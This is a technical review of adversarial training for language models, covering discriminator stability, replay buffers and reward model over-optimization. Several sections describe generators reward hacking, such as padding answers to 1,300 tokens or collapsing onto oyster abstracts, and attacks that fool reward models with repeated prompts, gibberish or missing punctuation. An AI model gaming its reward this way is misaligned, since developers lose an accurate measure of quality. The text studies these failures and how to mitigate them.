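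$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\,e^{\eta\log(\rho(y)/\pi(y))}=\pi(y)^{1-\eta}\,\rho(y)^{\eta}.$$

Each update multiplies the mismatch, measured in log-probability ratios between types, by $1-\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, each update removes a tenth of the mismatch, and the generator approaches the demonstrators smoothly. When $\eta$ is between 1 and 2, the generator overshoots but still settles. When $\eta$ is exactly 2, it swings back and forth forever. For example, a generator that starts with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60% for three types moves to 79%, 20% and 1%, then back. When $\eta$ is above 2, the swings grow with each update.

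The limits are much tighter when the discriminator lags behind the generator. With a lag of one update, swings start once $\eta$ exceeds 0.25 and grow once $\eta$ exceeds 1. With a lag of ten updates, they start at about 0.035 and grow above 0.15. Real models also have shared parameters and imperfect discriminators, so these thresholds don't translate into learning rates, but they show why the generator needs to learn more slowly when the discriminator lags. Training the discriminator more often reduces the lag, but five discriminator updates per generator update did not work for ScratchGAN.

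A KL penalty can help in two ways, depending on the reference model. If the reference is the generator at the start of each round, the penalty limits how far the generator moves in that round, and training to the optimum with strength $\beta$ is the same as taking a step of $\eta=1/\beta$. If the reference is the original model throughout, as in most recipes, the penalty mainly changes where training settles. In the simplified model, that point is

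$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}\,\rho(y)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and an original model at 20%, 20% and 60%, the generator would settle at about 41%, 29% and 29%, far from the demonstrators. With $\beta=0.001$, the value GAD and RARO use, the generator would match the demonstrators almost exactly, but the penalty would barely damp the swings. Stability in these systems therefore has to come mostly from small learning rates and limits on how much one update can change a probability.

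The swings in answer length when VARL's discriminator read full stories look like this kind of overshoot. Bou and colleagues saw a sawtooth pattern in RAL, where the generator's reward rose as it found features that fooled the discriminator, then dropped as the discriminator learned to recognize them. This pattern is a sign of progress if the generator moves on to new features each time, but it is cycling if the generator returns to old ones.

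### Forgetting and the replay buffer

A generator can return to an old trick once the discriminator has lost the ability to detect it. For example, if the generator stops restating the question, the discriminator's training data no longer contain restated questions. Later updates can then erase what the discriminator learned about them, even if each update is small, and restating the question earns a high reward again.

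In RARO, Cai and colleagues saw the generator cycle through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the discriminator. Their replay buffer keeps all past answers and supplies half of the comparisons the discriminator trains on. The generator still trains only on new answers. Removing the buffer caused the largest drop in RARO's ablation, from 41.3% to 35.4% on DeepMath, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference.

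After about 300 training steps, the discriminator's reward began to swing severely. Eventually the discriminator labeled every comparison a tie, so learning stopped. The reported accuracy comes from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, so it may understate the damage by the end of the run.

In the poetry run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the rewards of both roles oscillated despite the buffer. The validation score also oscillated, though it trended upward overall. Cai and colleagues compare this to image discriminators that overfit to passing quirks of the generator. They add that some of the oscillation might reflect real ambiguity, since a prompt can have several equally good poetic styles. The average reward can't distinguish between these explanations, but sampling poems from successive checkpoints could show whether the generator alternates between good styles or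 between tricks that fool the discriminator.

Replay also shifts the target. If a share $\lambda$ of the generated answers in the discriminator's data comes from an old distribution $h$, the best possible score becomes

$$\log\frac{\rho(y)}{(1-\lambda)\,\pi(y)+\lambda\,h(y)}$$

plus a constant. Suppose the generator has matched the demonstrators at 60%, 30% and 10%, but half of the discriminator's data still comes from its starting point of 20%, 20% and 60%. The discriminator sees type C in 35% of the generated answers and keeps penalizing it. The generator would settle at about 73% A, 27% B and no C at all. The distortion disappears if the buffer gradually replaces old answers with new ones. A long memory therefore protects better against old tricks, while a short one keeps the target more accurate.

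### Keeping recent negatives

*Persistent Negatives*, the second September 2026 paper on GAD, trains the discriminator on a mix of old and new comparisons. It stores the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with its prompt, demonstration and generated answer. Once enough are available, half of each discriminator batch of 256 comes from the store. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra training. Only new answers enter the GRPO update.

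The paper illustrates the effect with two types of answer. The demonstrator gives the first type 80% of the time and the second 20%, while the current generator does the reverse. Without old answers in the training data, the ideal discriminator scores the first type 2.77 higher than the second. Adding old answers that are evenly split between the types shrinks the gap to 2.01. The first type still scores higher, but a sudden change in the generator affects the reward less.

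The researchers trained each of two generators with and without the store, using three paired random seeds per generator. Both runs in a pair started from the same warm-up checkpoint and used the data in the same order. The table shows the average score on four test sets.

| Grader | Qwen2.5-7B, GAD | Qwen2.5-7B, with store | Llama 3.1-8B, GAD | Llama 3.1-8B, with store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 49.9 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
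| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 47.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The store helped in all 24 combinations of generator, grader and test set. The graders scored the same answers, so these results are not independent, but the paired seeds make chance a less likely explanation.

The store also steadied the discriminator's accuracy on new answers in the one run for which the paper reports it. The average rose only from 89.4% to 90.3%, but the standard deviation over time fell from 8.7 to 6.8 points. Dips below 50% fell from six to one, and the lowest value rose from 41% to 46%. The two discriminators judged answers from different generators, which may explain part of the difference. When the final discriminators scored the same 1,024 answers, their rankings within groups had an average correlation of 0.80, so the store had changed which answers scored highest.

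At 256 comparisons per step, the store covers only 16 steps of a 748-step run, so it no longer holds examples of a trick that the generator abandoned 100 steps ago. Its benefit more likely comes from smoothing sudden changes than from preventing long cycles like RARO's. The paper's theoretical argument for lower error assumes that old data reduce random variation by more than the bias they add. The experiments support this assumption only indirectly.

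### Slowing the discriminator down

RAL controls the pace of the two models more directly. After a warm-up period, it skips a discriminator update if the discriminator has recently been too accurate, as measured by a moving average of its accuracy on new answers before each update. In the experiment with grant abstracts, the threshold was 75% and the average kept 95% of its old value at each step. If accuracy jumped from 70% to 80% and stayed there, the average would cross the threshold after 14 steps. To keep the discriminator from falling too far behind, RAL forced an update after at most 50 skipped ones. For multiplication, the threshold was 90% and the limit was 20 skipped updates.

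For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues also used a replay buffer and averaged discriminator weights. The buffer holds about 512,000 answers from the last 500 generator batches. These answers and their matching demonstrations make up a third of the discriminator's training examples. Rewards come from a second copy of the discriminator, whose weights move 0.5% of the way toward those of the training copy after each update. A lasting change in the training copy therefore takes about 138 updates to carry over halfway to the second copy, which averages out short-lived quirks.

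Skipped updates and averaged weights both add delay, which makes swings more likely if the generator changes quickly. RAL's generator had a very low learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$, a fifth of GAD's, which probably made the delay less harmful.

The sawtooth pattern remained with all these measures in place. The discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on stored ones stayed high, so the generator was probably finding new strategies rather than returning to ones the discriminator had forgotten. The rate at which outside models misclassified the abstracts as real also fluctuated, though it recovered after each drop. Bou and colleagues list stability as a remaining weakness.

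VARL's accuracy cap, replay buffer and 20-step head start for the discriminator serve the same purpose, but Damani and colleagues don't isolate the effect of each.

When one model is both generator and discriminator, developers can adjust the balance between the roles by weighting their losses. Cai and colleagues tried this on poetry with RARO's smallest model. The validation score was 66.2 with a third of the weight on the generator's loss, 68.8 with two thirds and 64.0 with four fifths. None of these settings caused the run to fail. On DeepMath, validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% across several values of the tie rewards.

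### Relabeling the generator's correct answers

A discriminator is trained to give the generator's answers low scores even when they are correct, so its reward can become less reliable as the generator starts to answer correctly.

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a discriminator that scores every token of a solution. It uses a verifier to relabel the generator's correct solutions as additional demonstrations, so only failed solutions remain as examples to score low. Wu and colleagues introduced this change after early runs proved unstable, and report that it substantially improved both stability and final performance in their ablation.

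Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations, four solutions for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems. The generator's reward combined the verifier's result with the discriminator's score, which had a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. With this combined reward, a 3-billion-parameter generator averaged 33.5% accuracy on five mathematics tests, compared with 31.7% when the reward came from the verifier alone. A 4-billion-parameter generator averaged 41.6%, compared with 38.4%. The small weight also limits the harm an unstable discriminator score can do.

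Relabeling counts every correct solution as a demonstration, however common it is, so the discriminator no longer pushes the generator to match the demonstrators' mix of solutions, which is part of what makes a discriminator useful. In rePIRL's run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the generator's token choices fell from about 0.80 to 0.11, almost the same as the 0.12 from training on the verifier alone. Relabeling therefore suits tasks that need correct solutions but not varied ones.

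### Remedies with direct evidence

Experiments that added or removed one remedy and kept the rest of the method the same support five of these remedies: GAD's discriminator warm-up, RARO's replay buffer, the store of recent comparisons, GRGC's calibration and rePIRL's relabeling. There are no such comparisons for the accuracy limits in RAL and VARL, for RAL's averaged weights and replay buffer, or for leaving out GRPO's division in RARO and VARL. These measures may work well, but a successful run that combines several of them doesn't show which ones were necessary.

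For a system like GAD, the warm-up, the store and the calibration term are reasonable first choices, since all three have been tested directly and add little computation. Neither September paper combines the store with calibration, so using both may gain less than the sum of their separate gains. In the table, "tested" means that an experiment isolated the remedy's effect in at least one adversarial system for language models.

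| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator changes erratically from the first adversarial steps | The discriminator can't yet recognize demonstrations | Its accuracy before adversarial training starts | Warm up the discriminator (tested) |
| All generated answers score near the minimum and the generator barely improves | The discriminator separates the two sets too easily | Accuracy on new answers, and whether better answers still score higher | Warm up the generator (tested); skip discriminator updates above an accuracy limit (untested) |
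| Updates are full-sized although scores within groups are almost equal | GRPO amplifies noise | Share of groups with less than 15% of the overall score spread | Calibrate the spread (tested); leave out the division by the standard deviation (untested) |
| Length or the mix of answer types swings back and forth | The generator moves too far before the discriminator responds, or the discriminator relies on a shortcut | Length and answer types at successive checkpoints | Lower the generator's learning rate (untested for this purpose); hide the shortcut from the discriminator (tested) |
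| Old faults return, or the discriminator ends up calling every pair a tie | The discriminator has forgotten earlier answers | Its accuracy on stored answers from earlier in the run | Replay buffer (tested) |
| The discriminator's accuracy briefly drops below 50% | The generator has changed suddenly | Accuracy on new answers before every update | Store of recent comparisons (tested); averaged discriminator weights (untested) |
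| Correct answers score lower as the generator improves | The labels mark correct generated answers as bad | Average scores of correct and incorrect answers | Relabel correct answers as demonstrations (tested; needs a verifier) |
| Reward rises and falls in a sawtooth while outside quality improves | The generator finds new features and the discriminator catches up | Accuracy on stored answers, and an outside measure of quality | None needed unless old faults return |

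## Discriminators and reward models tested under optimization

Reinforcement learning pushes a generator toward whatever raises its score, so a scorer that does well on a test set can still fail once training starts. Papers on adversarial training often argue that discriminators handle this better than preference reward models. Ye and colleagues contrast GAD's discriminator, which keeps adapting, with conventional reward models, which are fixed and "prone to reward hacking". This contrast mixes the type of label, which records either an answer's origin or people's preferences, with whether developers keep updating the scorer.

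### Four combinations

InstructGPT is the standard example of using preference labels with a frozen reward model, but preference reward models can also be updated. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons of their newest models' answers and retrained both the preference model and the generator about once a week. GAD, RARO and RAL use origin labels and train the discriminator alongside the generator. Frozen discriminators are rarer and appear mostly as experimental controls.

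| | Frozen scorer | Scorer updated as the generator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels record origin | The control in GAD's test, described below | GAD, RARO, RAL |
| Labels record preference | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant |

Papers often treat the two differences as one, partly because developers can update a discriminator at every step without paying anyone to judge the latest answers.

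An easy way to update a preference model is to mark the generator's current samples as worse than a fixed set of good ones, but this gradually turns the model into a discriminator. *CoRe* (2026), a method for video generation, continually refits its reward model on the generator's current samples. It uses a three-way version of the Bradley–Terry loss so that the model keeps measuring quality rather than how real a video looks.

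### How frozen reward models fail

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to measure how good the generator's answers really were.

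The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. This is over-optimization. Gao and colleagues measured how far the generator had moved by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\parallel\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the generator before reinforcement learning, and found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The score starts at zero, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it improves, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further movement erodes the gains. The derivative is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The score is back to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the generator is worse than before training. (The formula doesn't hold very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.)

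Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the generator unchanged, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, with values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ specific to this method. They chose this formula using data for $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The same value of $\alpha$ fitted the reinforcement learning runs for every size of proxy, so larger proxies did better because their $\beta$ was smaller, which makes the gold score peak later and higher. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at any given divergence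 from the initial model was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in true quality. Selecting for higher scores would still improve answers on average, by half as much as the scores rise. The proxies must have made another kind of error, such as giving high scores to unusual answers that were bad.

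Over-optimization doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Gao and colleagues describe it as a problem of "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models". It also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes win rates under direct preference optimization and similar methods. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

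### Newer reward models

Over-optimization has persisted as models have improved. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula, which also includes the amount of preference data, fit the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99% and held across model sizes, levels of label noise and two optimization methods.

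In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in three of the leading public reward models of 2024. They trained an attacking generator to write bad answers that a reward model would score highly. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the generator's answer higher than the ordinary answer it was paired with, but human annotators preferred the ordinary answer.

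| Reward model | Parameters | A weakness the attack found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | Answers that merely repeat the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | Answers without punctuation | 79% |

With about 50 pairs per model, the difference between the two Nemotron models could be due to chance, but the largest model was clearly not safe despite its size. These rates come from a deliberate search for failures. When Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a generator on the same rewards for too long, its answers met this test 18% to 24% of the time.

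*Cooper* (2025) shows a failure of this kind during ordinary training on mathematics problems. With a frozen reward model, the generator's accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model trained alongside the generator, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. Accuracy also improved steadily when the reward came from a rule-based check of the answers.

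### Freezing GAD's discriminator

Ye and colleagues compared a frozen discriminator with the co-trained one in ordinary GAD. For the frozen version, they first trained the generator for one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. They then held it fixed while they trained the discriminator for two epochs to tell the generator's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator on its scores.

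With the frozen discriminator, reward hacking began after about 300 steps. The generator's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329 on the main test set. GAD showed no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

Both discriminators learned from origin labels, so those labels can't be what protected GAD. The frozen discriminator failed much as a frozen preference model does, while the co-trained one could learn to score overlong answers lower once the generator began to write them. A preference reward model could learn to do the same from new comparisons if raters disliked the padding.

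PARED's frozen discriminators also drove answers to several times their proper length, which suggests that this failure isn't specific to GAD. But GAD's test doesn't show how a preference reward model would have performed, since Ye and colleagues didn't train one. Their frozen discriminator may have been unusually fragile because it was trained on answers from only two models, whereas developers can train a preference reward model on answers from many.

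### A frozen judge against a co-trained discriminator

Bou and colleagues also compared frozen and co-trained scorers. They prompted the generator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to write a plausible research abstract but did not name a field. All 5,000 demonstrations were medical or biomedical, and the generator had to discover this subject.

In the frozen run, the reward came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Haiku received a generated abstract and a randomly chosen real one, and had to pick the real one. The generator's reward was 1 if Haiku chose wrongly and 0 otherwise. This reward rose steadily, but the abstracts became more alike. After 2,000 steps, 125 of 128 were about Pacific oysters exposed to microplastics, though no two had the same wording. With RAL's co-trained discriminator, almost all the abstracts were biomedical by the end, but their variety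 fell early on and then recovered.

Haiku could identify the oyster abstracts as off topic. Bou and colleagues used it with a different prompt to measure how many abstracts were clearly biomedical, and the frozen run failed by that measure. Although the training prompt described the real abstracts as medical and biomedical, Haiku still accepted the oyster abstracts as real. A frozen judge can therefore miss a problem under the prompt that sets the reward, even though it can detect the problem under another prompt.

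Freezing was only one of the differences between the two runs:

| | Frozen run | Co-trained run |
|---|---|---|
| Updates during training | None | Regular, with pauses when the discriminator was too accurate |
| Training on the demonstrations | None | Yes |
| Scoring model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B, from the generator's own model family |
| What it read | A generated abstract and a real one | One abstract at a time |
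| Told that the real abstracts were biomedical | Yes | No |
| Shown the generator's instruction | No | Yes |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | A probability |

Bou and colleagues gave Haiku the real abstract and the hint about the field to make its task easier, so those two differences probably don't explain its failure. The other differences might, especially that Haiku wasn't trained on the demonstrations and had to rely on a general idea of what real abstracts look like. Testing a Qwen3-14B discriminator that was trained on the demonstrations and then frozen would show how much of RAL's advantage came from continued updates.

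The comparison has no bearing on preference labels, because both scorers answered a question about origin.

### A preference model and an adversarially trained detector

In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (August 2025), Wei, Lu and colleagues compared a preference reward model with what they call an adversarially trained detector. The generator was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which wrote Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions.

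The preference reward model learned from AI judgments. One prompted model argued for a greeting, another argued against it, and two more reached and reviewed a verdict. This produced 7,896 pairs of better and worse greetings, and 80% of them were used for training.

The detector was a language model prompted to judge whether a greeting was good or bad. A second model generated bad greetings meant to be hard to detect, and whenever the detector missed one, the method revised the detector's instructions. The detector also received corrections on greetings with known labels. Neither step changed its weights. Using the finished prompt, the detector then supplied a reward of 0 or 1 for GRPO. Wei and colleagues describe no further revision of the prompt during that stage.

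This detector is therefore very different from GAD's discriminator. Its labels describe quality rather than origin, and it appears to have stayed frozen while the generator trained. Both scorers in the study are best classed as frozen models of quality, and the adversary's only role was to help prepare one of them.

The table shows the percentage of greetings that human evaluators rated acceptable.

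| Training | Common occasions | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 53.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then preference reward model | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then detector | 93.0 | 90.2 |
| Detector alone | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| Preference reward model alone | Did not converge | Did not converge |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the detector works better, and the highest scores came from using it without supervised fine-tuning. But when both methods started from the supervised model, the preference reward model scored 1.6 and 1.0 points higher. Every percentage is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with each being based on 500 greetings. If so, gaps this small could easily be due to chance.

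The clearest difference is that the detector could be used to train the original model, while the preference reward model couldn't. Wei and colleagues don't establish why. The detector was no stricter than the reward model. On 2,000 test greetings, labeled good or poor by how often users had clicked on and copied them, the detector accepted 98% of the good ones and 27% of the poor ones.

### POLAR: origin labels as preparation for preferences

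Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, used both kinds of label to train one scorer. Their method, policy discriminative learning (POLAR), begins with answers from many different language models. Each training example has a prompt $x$, two answers $y_A$ and $y_A'$ from one model, and an answer $y_B$ from another. The reward model reads two answers at a time and learns to give a higher score when both come from the same model:

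$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_A,y_A')-r(x,y_A,y_B)\big).$$

GAD's discriminator learns to recognize answers from the model that the generator should imitate. POLAR's reward model learns to measure how similar two answers are, whichever models wrote them. People then rank three answers to each prompt in a new set. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns which similarities matter by training to score the second-best answer above the worst. While the generator trains, the reward model stays frozen and scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt.

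Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five public preference reward models. WorldPM was the strongest of the five in every case. It has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the larger POLAR model. The table shows the generators' average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Generator | Before training | With WorldPM, 72B | With POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
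| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

Unlike the preference models, POLAR saw a reference answer for every prompt during reinforcement learning. A further experiment separates this advantage from the effect of pretraining. Dou and colleagues fitted three 7-billion-parameter reward models to the same human rankings and used each to train InternLM3. InternLM3 averaged 59.7 with an ordinary preference model, 60.8 with one that also read the reference answer, and 63.2 with full POLAR. About 30% of POLAR's lead over the ordinary model therefore came from the references and the rest from pretraining on origin, which took extra computing that the other two models didn't get.

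The reference answers weren't enough by themselves. Supervised fine-tuning on them left InternLM3 at 56.4, about where it started.

Much of this difference did not show up in tests of preference accuracy. Without the pretraining, POLAR's reward models were still competitive at predicting which answer people prefer, but generators trained with them were clearly worse. POLAR is good evidence that labels showing where a text came from can improve a preference reward model. It provides no evidence about co-training, because all of these reward models stayed fixed while the generator trained.

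### Adversarial training for preference reward models

Developers can also use an adversary to strengthen a preference reward model before the generator trains on it. Bukharin and colleagues used their attack to find weaknesses in public reward models, then used it to repair their own, a method they call Adv-RM.

The attacker needs some sign that an answer is bad, so Adv-RM uses a second reward model. If $r_1$ is the score from the model under attack and $r_2$ is the other model's score, the attacker's reward is

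$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y),$$

as long as $r_1$ is higher than the average for ordinary answers to the prompt. With $\lambda$ above 1, the attacker looks for answers that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes. A check against a gold model supports this approach. The attack's measure of disagreement between the two models said almost nothing about the quality of ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but the attacker's answers were usually worse where the disagreement was larger (−0.70).

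Adv-RM then adds about 1,000 new pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attacker's answer as the loser, and trains a new reward model from scratch. Nobody reads these pairs. The attacker's answer is labeled the loser because the attacker wrote it and it passed the filters, so the preference dataset now includes labels based on an answer's origin. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack no longer worked.

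With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the generator kept improving for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. In the experiments with a gold model, the generator's best score rose only a little, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final generator worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The whole process took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

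In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for a reward model's errors without using reinforcement learning to train an attacker. Their method, REFORM, uses a generator that already writes good answers. At each position, REFORM considers the generator's most likely next tokens and chooses one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a good answer that scores too low. In the same way, a generator trained on reversed preferences produces bad answers that score too high.

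REFORM does this for only 5% of the training pairs, about 2,100 of 42,537 in one dataset and 3,800 of 75,077 in another. It keeps the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking, adds them to the data with the correct labels and retrains. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy when test answers contained padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. Retraining did not noticeably reduce their accuracy on unaltered answers or the quality of generators trained with them.

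In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against another. They also point out that the Adv-RM study didn't test its models against standard attacks. They trained models on a combination of typing errors, swapped tokens, inserted sentences and small changes to the numbers that represent each token. Reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking and produced better generators.

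All three methods finish before the generator starts training, so they can't fix weaknesses that training later exposes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), patterns that the preference reward model rewarded spread to most of the generator's answers in clinical counseling and creative writing. They also appeared in its reasoning, which the reward model didn't evaluate. The paper's method, Dynalize, keeps the reward model but adds penalties for bad patterns as they emerge and updates those penalties during training. With these penalties, training could continue for longer and produced better answers.

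Retraining the reward model on the same patterns did not prevent the hacking, and its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. To prevent hacking, an update to a scorer therefore has to change the scores that the generator is exploiting. Like co-trained discriminators, Dynalize can react to a pattern only after the generator has begun to produce it.

### The missing comparison

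None of these studies compares a co-trained discriminator with a reward model of human preferences using equal data and compute. Ye and colleagues and Bou and colleagues compared only scorers that judged a text's origin. Wei and colleagues compared two frozen scorers that judged quality, and Dou and colleagues kept every scorer frozen. VARL's story experiment included a frozen preference judge but used it alongside the discriminator. RARO's iterative DPO baseline used demonstrations, not human choices, as the preferred answers.

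A direct test would train the same generator in all four ways, with the same prompts and scorers of the same size. It would also have to define what counts as equal data, because a thousand demonstrations and a thousand comparisons take different amounts of human work. In addition, an updated preference model needs new comparisons throughout training, while a discriminator can reuse its demonstrations. Matching the number of labels could therefore favor a different method than matching the hours of human work.

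## Which source of feedback to use

Demonstrations are often free because people have already written them for another purpose. RAL used grant abstracts published by the US National Institutes of Health, and RARO used 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. Comparisons seldom exist already because someone has to read two of the generator's own answers and pick one. Cai and colleagues say that collecting them is often slow and expensive.

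If nobody has written demonstrations yet, comparisons may take less expert time to collect. For example, an expert who needs 40 minutes to write an answer and 4 minutes to compare two could make 10,000 comparisons in the time it takes to write 1,000 demonstrations. But comparisons go out of date as the generator changes, while the same demonstrations can be used for a whole run. If the developers spread the 10,000 comparisons over five updates of the reward model, each update adds only 2,000. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons in total.

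The choice also affects which prompts training can use. A preference reward model can score answers to prompts that nobody has labeled, and InstructGPT's last step used 31,000 such prompts. A discriminator needs demonstrations and generated answers for the same prompts. If all the demonstrations were about cooking and half the generated answers were about tax, the discriminator could recognize the tax answers by their subject and score them near zero, however good they were. RAL avoids this by adding the matching demonstration to the discriminator's data for each generated answer.

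### Memory and computing

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. In a common setup, the weights, gradients and optimizer's running averages take about 16 bytes per parameter, while a frozen model takes 2. The table applies these figures to a generator with 7 billion parameters, a scorer of the same size where one is used, and a frozen reference model for every method except supervised fine-tuning. It leaves out the memory needed to process the text, which can be large.

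| Training | Data | Answers the generator writes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | None | 112 GB |
| Direct preference optimization against stored answers, as in SODA | Demonstrations | One batch in advance | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a frozen preference reward model | Comparisons | New ones at every step | 140 GB |
| GRPO with one model as generator and discriminator | Demonstrations | New ones at every step | 126 GB |
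| GRPO with a separate co-trained discriminator | Demonstrations | New ones at every step | 238 GB |

Cai and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization on 8 H100 GPUs at every model size. RARO used 16 for generators with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters and 32 for those with 7 billion. Training with a verifier used the same number of GPUs as RARO, so the extra hardware was mostly due to reinforcement learning. On Countdown, each RARO step took about 1.4 GPU-hours, compared with 1.2 with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps.

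RAL's grant experiment shows how much memory a separate discriminator can need. By the same rule, training its 235-billion-parameter discriminator takes about 3.8 terabytes, the memory of 47 H100s, while the 32-billion-parameter generator needs 7 H100s. The difference in computation is much smaller, because the discriminator uses about 22 billion of its parameters for each token and writes a single letter per abstract. Bou and colleagues call the discriminator's size a practical bottleneck, but developers can discard the discriminator after training, so running the finished generator takes no extra memory or computation.

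Reinforcement learning also requires a lot of generated text. Using fewer than 20,000 demonstrations, RAL's generator had written about 2 million abstracts by step 2,000. On the multiplication task, RAL with its two larger discriminators came close to the verifier's results after about 2 million answers and needed another million to match them.

### Whether a generator can surpass its demonstrators

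A generator that matched its demonstrators exactly would be no better than they are. Let $W(y,y')$ be the probability that a judge prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, counting a tie as half a win, so that $W(y,y')+W(y',y)=1$. The generator's win rate against new demonstrations is

$$\sum_{y,\,y'}\pi(y)\,\rho(y')\,W(y,y').$$

If $\pi=\rho$, exchanging $y$ and $y'$ leaves the sum unchanged but replaces $W$ with $1-W$, so the sum must be one half for any judge and any standard of quality. A win rate well above 50% therefore shows that the generator differs from its target in a way that the judge prefers.

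A generator can be more accurate than its demonstrators by leaving out their rarer mistakes. If 60% of demonstrators answer a question correctly and the others make assorted errors, an exact imitator is right 60% of the time, while a generator that always gives the most common answer is right every time. But if the most common answer is a popular myth, that generator is always wrong.

The table shows how often a judge model preferred a trained generator's output to its demonstrator's. Zeng and colleagues trained a generator with 1 billion parameters on summaries by a model with 6.9 billion. The last row is for generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), which has no separate discriminator. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested GSIL on conversations.

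| Experiment | Source of the demonstrations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| VARL, stories | Reddit users | 22% |
| RARO, poems | Published poets | 25% |
| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | A larger model trained on human preferences | 33%, up from 24% after supervised fine-tuning |
| GSIL, conversations | Language models | About 60% |

GSIL's generator did better than its demonstrations. These were the preferred answers in a dataset of comparisons, so each was better than one alternative but not necessarily good. GSIL also favors the demonstrators' more common answers. GAD's largest generator also scored above GPT-5-Chat, the model it was trained to imitate, perhaps because its answers were longer. The quality of the demonstrations is therefore a ceiling only for exact imitation, and real generators can end up above or below it.

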